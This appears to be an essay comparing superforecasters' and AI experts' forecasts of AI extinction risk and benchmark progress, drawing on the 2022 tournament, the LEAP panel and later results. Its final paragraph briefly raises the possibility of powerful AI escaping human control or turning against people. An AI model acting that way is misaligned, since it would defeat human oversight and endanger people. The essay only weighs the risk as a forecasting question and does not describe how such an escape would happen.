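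A small effect was partly inevitable. A forecaster who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't, without contradiction, expect more than a one in ten chance of later raising that figure to 1%, because a tenth of 1% is already the full 0.1%. Participants may also have misjudged what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new AI policies to change their estimates very little, yet several had just lowered theirs because of political developments.

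### Ignorance and selection

The study is good evidence that ignorance of the arguments doesn't explain these sceptics' low estimates. They spent far more time on the project than their opponents did, and could summarise the case for concern much as its supporters would. The reviews of Carlsmith's report support the same conclusion. Good Judgment classed ten of the 21 reviewers as AI experts, and their median initial estimate of the risk was about 0.15%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group. One of the ten, however, gave 15%.

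But the organisers chose the sceptics because they were sceptical. The sceptics had heard months of argument in the tournament and still gave less than 1%, so unsurprisingly another two months barely moved them. The result can't show how a typical superforecaster would respond to the same effort. Being able to repeat an argument also doesn't prove that someone has judged it well, and that applies equally to the concerned group, whom the organisers had also chosen for their views.

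Experts are also often stubborn when they debate each other. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars said their adversarial collaborations had changed their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

The AI experts' higher estimates may reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to numbers one has already seen. The tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%, and the experts' median for extinction was 3%. Members of the public changed their answers when researchers showed them different numbers. However, the superforecasters had the same list as the experts and gave far lower estimates. Anchoring could also have held the experts' estimates down. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected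 that others had avoided going above an earlier estimate of 10% because they saw it as the most alarming respectable answer.

Recruitment is a more serious concern. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so their estimates may reflect years of discussion within one community, and many similar answers may be little more evidence than one. The 2023 study didn't avoid this problem, because its organisers found the concerned participants partly through Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk and paid for the study. But some people join the movement because they already find the arguments convincing. These are reasons to trust the experts' figure less, but they don't show that the superforecasters' figure is right.

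Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. When the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the major threats to humanity, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share.

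## How superforecasters' AI predictions have turned out

By mid-2025 the organisers of the 2022 tournament could score 38 of its questions. Four were about how well AI would do on particular tests. Superforecasters had underestimated AI's performance on all four, and so had the experts, though by less.

Three of the tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of problems that researchers use to score AI systems. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, including law and medicine. QuALITY contains questions about passages several thousand words long. The fourth is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best secondary-school mathematicians, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the actual outcomes, as the Forecasting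 Research Institute reported them.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

On average, the experts gave these results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Superforecasters had made a similar mistake before. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2021 contest in which they expected the best model to score 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, and many thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best score was about 50%.

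### How far the results favour the experts

The last column of the table shows how many times more probable each result was according to the experts' forecasts than according to the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these ratios to get about 65 to 1. Someone who was undecided about which group understood AI progress better would then be more than 98% confident that the experts did.

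But the results were closely connected. The same general advances in language models raised scores in mathematics, exams and reading, so a forecaster who underestimated those advances would probably have predicted too low a score on every test. If the four results should count as only one, the fair ratio is that of a typical single result, about 2.8 to 1 (the fourth root of 65). The undecided person would then be only 74% confident in the experts.

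The four results are only partly independent. A model can do well on MMLU largely by knowing many facts, while Olympiad problems require long chains of reasoning that the models of 2022 couldn't sustain, so a forecaster could easily have been right about one and wrong about the other. If the four results together carry as much information as two independent ones, the ratio is about 8 to 1. Nobody asked the participants how likely they thought the results were to occur together, so a more exact figure would be guesswork.

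Even the 65 to 1 figure would apply only to forecasts of AI's performance on tests. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering in their own fields, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

One question due to resolve in 2030 could add a good deal to this evidence. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and the five AI experts who answered gave 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't.

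### Forecasts made since 2025

The tournament forecasts predate ChatGPT, so superforecasters might have done better after seeing modern AI. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the same institute has surveyed since June 2025, can be used to check this. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people working in industry or policy. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and a large sample of the public.

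In LEAP's first three surveys, superforecasters and experts no longer differed much. On forecasts where a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress, the two groups showed no statistically significant difference in 69% of cases. Superforecasters predicted less progress in 26% and more in 4%. But these were not the same experts as in 2022, so the results don't show that superforecasters had moved toward the experts' view. The institute chose LEAP's experts for their prominence, whereas many of the 2022 experts had links to effective altruism.

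*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many of the panel's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. The table combines those results with the institute's figures.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | Experts 31%, superforecasters similar | About 40% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2027 | Experts 55%, superforecasters similar | 94% by September 2026 |
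| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score, end of 2026 | Experts 14%, superforecasters under 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Superforecasters 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath consists of hundreds of original problems that typically take specialist mathematicians hours or days to solve. The best AI score was 19% when the panel made its forecasts. The panel underestimated the 2025 result modestly, since its median expert had given roughly a 25% chance of a score above 41%. It underestimated the 2026 result by much more. The median expert had given only a 25% chance of a score above 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years early.

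Some of the jump may come from corrections to the test. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the test's makers fixed errors in 42% of the problems in June 2026. A model that solves a problem gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so people who forecast in 2025 were predicting scores on a test where a perfect score may have been impossible. But this is unlikely to explain the whole forecasting error, because AI also did better than expected on other measures.

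LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) is a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a top score of 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A reader commented that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers, and that the previous leaders had solved one each. With so few problems, a couple of lucky solutions can be mistaken for years of progress.

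METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It was an hour and a half when the institute began asking about it on 20 April 2026. Less than three weeks later, METR added a model with a time horizon of three hours and six minutes. That rise was about 80% of the increase that superforecasters expected by the end of the year.

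Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, that experts did somewhat better, and that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd had publicly argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, which may have influenced the choice of forecasts. But on FrontierMath and METR's measure, superforecasters and experts were off by similar amounts.

Forecasters were better at predicting AI's effect on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. That partly supports the sceptics' view that society changes slowly even when technology moves fast. The revenue figures are evidence against that view, because customers were paying for AI sooner than superforecasters expected.

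### Whether base rates caused the error

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected too much progress in two technologies other than AI. Their median forecast was that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the true figure was about 10,000. These errors are evidence against the idea that superforecasters missed AI progress because they always expect too little change.

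The experts were even further off, predicting $3.50 for hydrogen and 600,000 tonnes for carbon capture. Superforecasters therefore expected less change than experts in both climate technology and AI, which made their forecasts more accurate than the experts' in climate technology but less accurate in AI. Critics are right that superforecasters tend to stay closer to the past. But someone choosing a method in 2022 couldn't have known from this tendency alone which forecasts it would make less accurate.

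Forecasters do not always underestimate AI. In an analysis Open Philanthropy published of an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI progress, the outcomes were spread fairly evenly across the ranges that forecasters had predicted. If forecasters had been too pessimistic about AI, the outcomes would have clustered at the optimistic end.

The institute also compared participants in the 2022 tournament with two mechanical rules. The no-change forecast keeps a quantity at its latest value, and trend extrapolation continues its recent rate of change. Over the 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have beaten the no-change forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

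These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Participants would have done better on those questions by relying more on history. But on the AI questions, a no-change forecast would have missed all four results, because it would have put every benchmark score at its 2022 level and ruled out an Olympiad gold medal.

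Extrapolating the recent trend would have worked much better on at least one benchmark, MATH. The best score was about 7% in 2021 and about 50% by the middle of 2022. A straight line through those points reaches 100% around the end of 2023, which is too fast but closer to the truth than a forecast that the eventual result was very unlikely. Superforecasters' mistake was to discount the most recent history, perhaps because one sudden jump seemed a poor guide to the next two years. A trend line drawn in 2021, however, would have been nearly flat and misleading.

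The critics' explanation is hard to test because the term "base rate" covers both kinds of reasoning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he predicted the share of American ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. He started from 0.27% in late 2024, looked at how quickly other technologies had spread, and assumed the share would double every year. That gives 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030.

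The experts' median for 2027 was 7.3%, which amounts to tripling every year. Both forecasts imply rapid growth from the same starting point, but at different rates. Mayland thought the experts had paid too little attention to the slow work of manufacturing cars and satisfying regulators city by city.

Mayland relied less on history when forecasting whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. People had worked on them for about a century on average and solved only one. Yet he gave a 40% chance that AI would help solve another by 2030, roughly double the median forecast among either superforecasters or experts. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from a solution.

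In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. Mayland had given only a 2% chance by 2027, but his forecast will still count as correct because the question requires the institute that awards the prize to accept the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. Mayland co-authored the LEAP study, so he may not be a typical superforecaster, but his account shows that superforecasters can start from a base rate and end up far from it.

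Todd's explanation of his own mistakes points more clearly to base rates. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 Todd couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the new trend and the old one. Expecting a return to the old trend is a form of reasoning from base rates, and here it made his forecasts too low. Todd also treated a rise from 10% to 12% as comparable to an earlier rise from 2% to 4%. If scores grow by a steady multiple, the better comparison is a rise from 10% to 20%.

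### Forecasters who came close

Another group predicted AI's progress in 2025 much more accurately. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media, forecast the year's results. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Benchmark, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
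| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. The group's FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact, while the LEAP experts, who answered several months later, predicted 31%. So at least people who followed the field closely could have foreseen AI's progress in mathematics that year.

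Respondents who thought machines would surpass human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who gave later dates. They did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant. This counts against the idea that forecasters must abandon the outside view to predict AI's progress. A person can correctly extrapolate next year's benchmark scores and still doubt that AI will soon take over everyone's work.

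This group also made mistakes. Its median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, about half the actual $30.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, which was reasonable given past growth, but it rose almost fivefold. The group also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

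### How superforecasters have changed their minds

By spring 2026, superforecasters had raised their expectations for AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panel members again rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months, while the experts' average rose about half as much, from 7.86 to 8.06.

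In 2026, superforecasters gave a 31.5% chance that AI would reach level 9 or above by 2040, compared with 35% among experts. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given transformative AI a 3.8% chance by 2070. The two forecasts are not directly comparable, because different people made them and the earlier question required a year of economic growth above 15%. Still, the superforecasters in 2026 took the possibility of a transformation seriously.

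Superforecasters also gave slightly earlier dates than the experts for some milestones. Both groups thought there was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

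Forecasters can predict an early date for an AI milestone without being impressed by it. In an earlier LEAP survey, superforecasters gave the earliest date for AI beating their own group's score on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects to calling them bullish. Many of them thought such a win would mean little, because the human score dates from 2024 and one of the many AI systems tested might beat it by luck. Good Judgment has an interest in this argument because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the forecasters did give these reasons.

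The revisions make it harder to blame superforecasters' low forecasts on a refusal to depart from historical base rates, because they moved twice as far as the experts in nine months. But they had started lower and so had more room to move, and they may have been slow to accept evidence that others had already taken into account. Superforecasters usually start from a base rate and revise it as evidence arrives, which can make them late when a technology improves faster than they revise.

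### From progress to risk

If forecasters who are accurate in the short run also judge distant risks better, their estimates of those risks should count for more. The institute therefore checked whether the most accurate participants in the 2022 tournament were more or less worried than the rest. Accuracy on the 38 questions had close to zero correlation with estimates of each of the various risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

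The tournament therefore doesn't show that the best forecasters were the most worried about AI, as critics might claim, or the least worried, as defenders might. But it is a weak test for AI in particular, because most of the 38 questions were about other subjects and participants could score well by predicting that rare events wouldn't happen. Ranking people by the four AI results alone wouldn't help much, because it would mostly identify those who had been optimistic about language models in 2022.

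Correcting an error about timing would close only part of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts on extinction risk. When superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1%, while AI experts put it at 2% without that assumption. To raise their estimate, superforecasters would need evidence that powerful AI is likely to escape human control or turn against people, and AI's scores in mathematics and programming provide very little.
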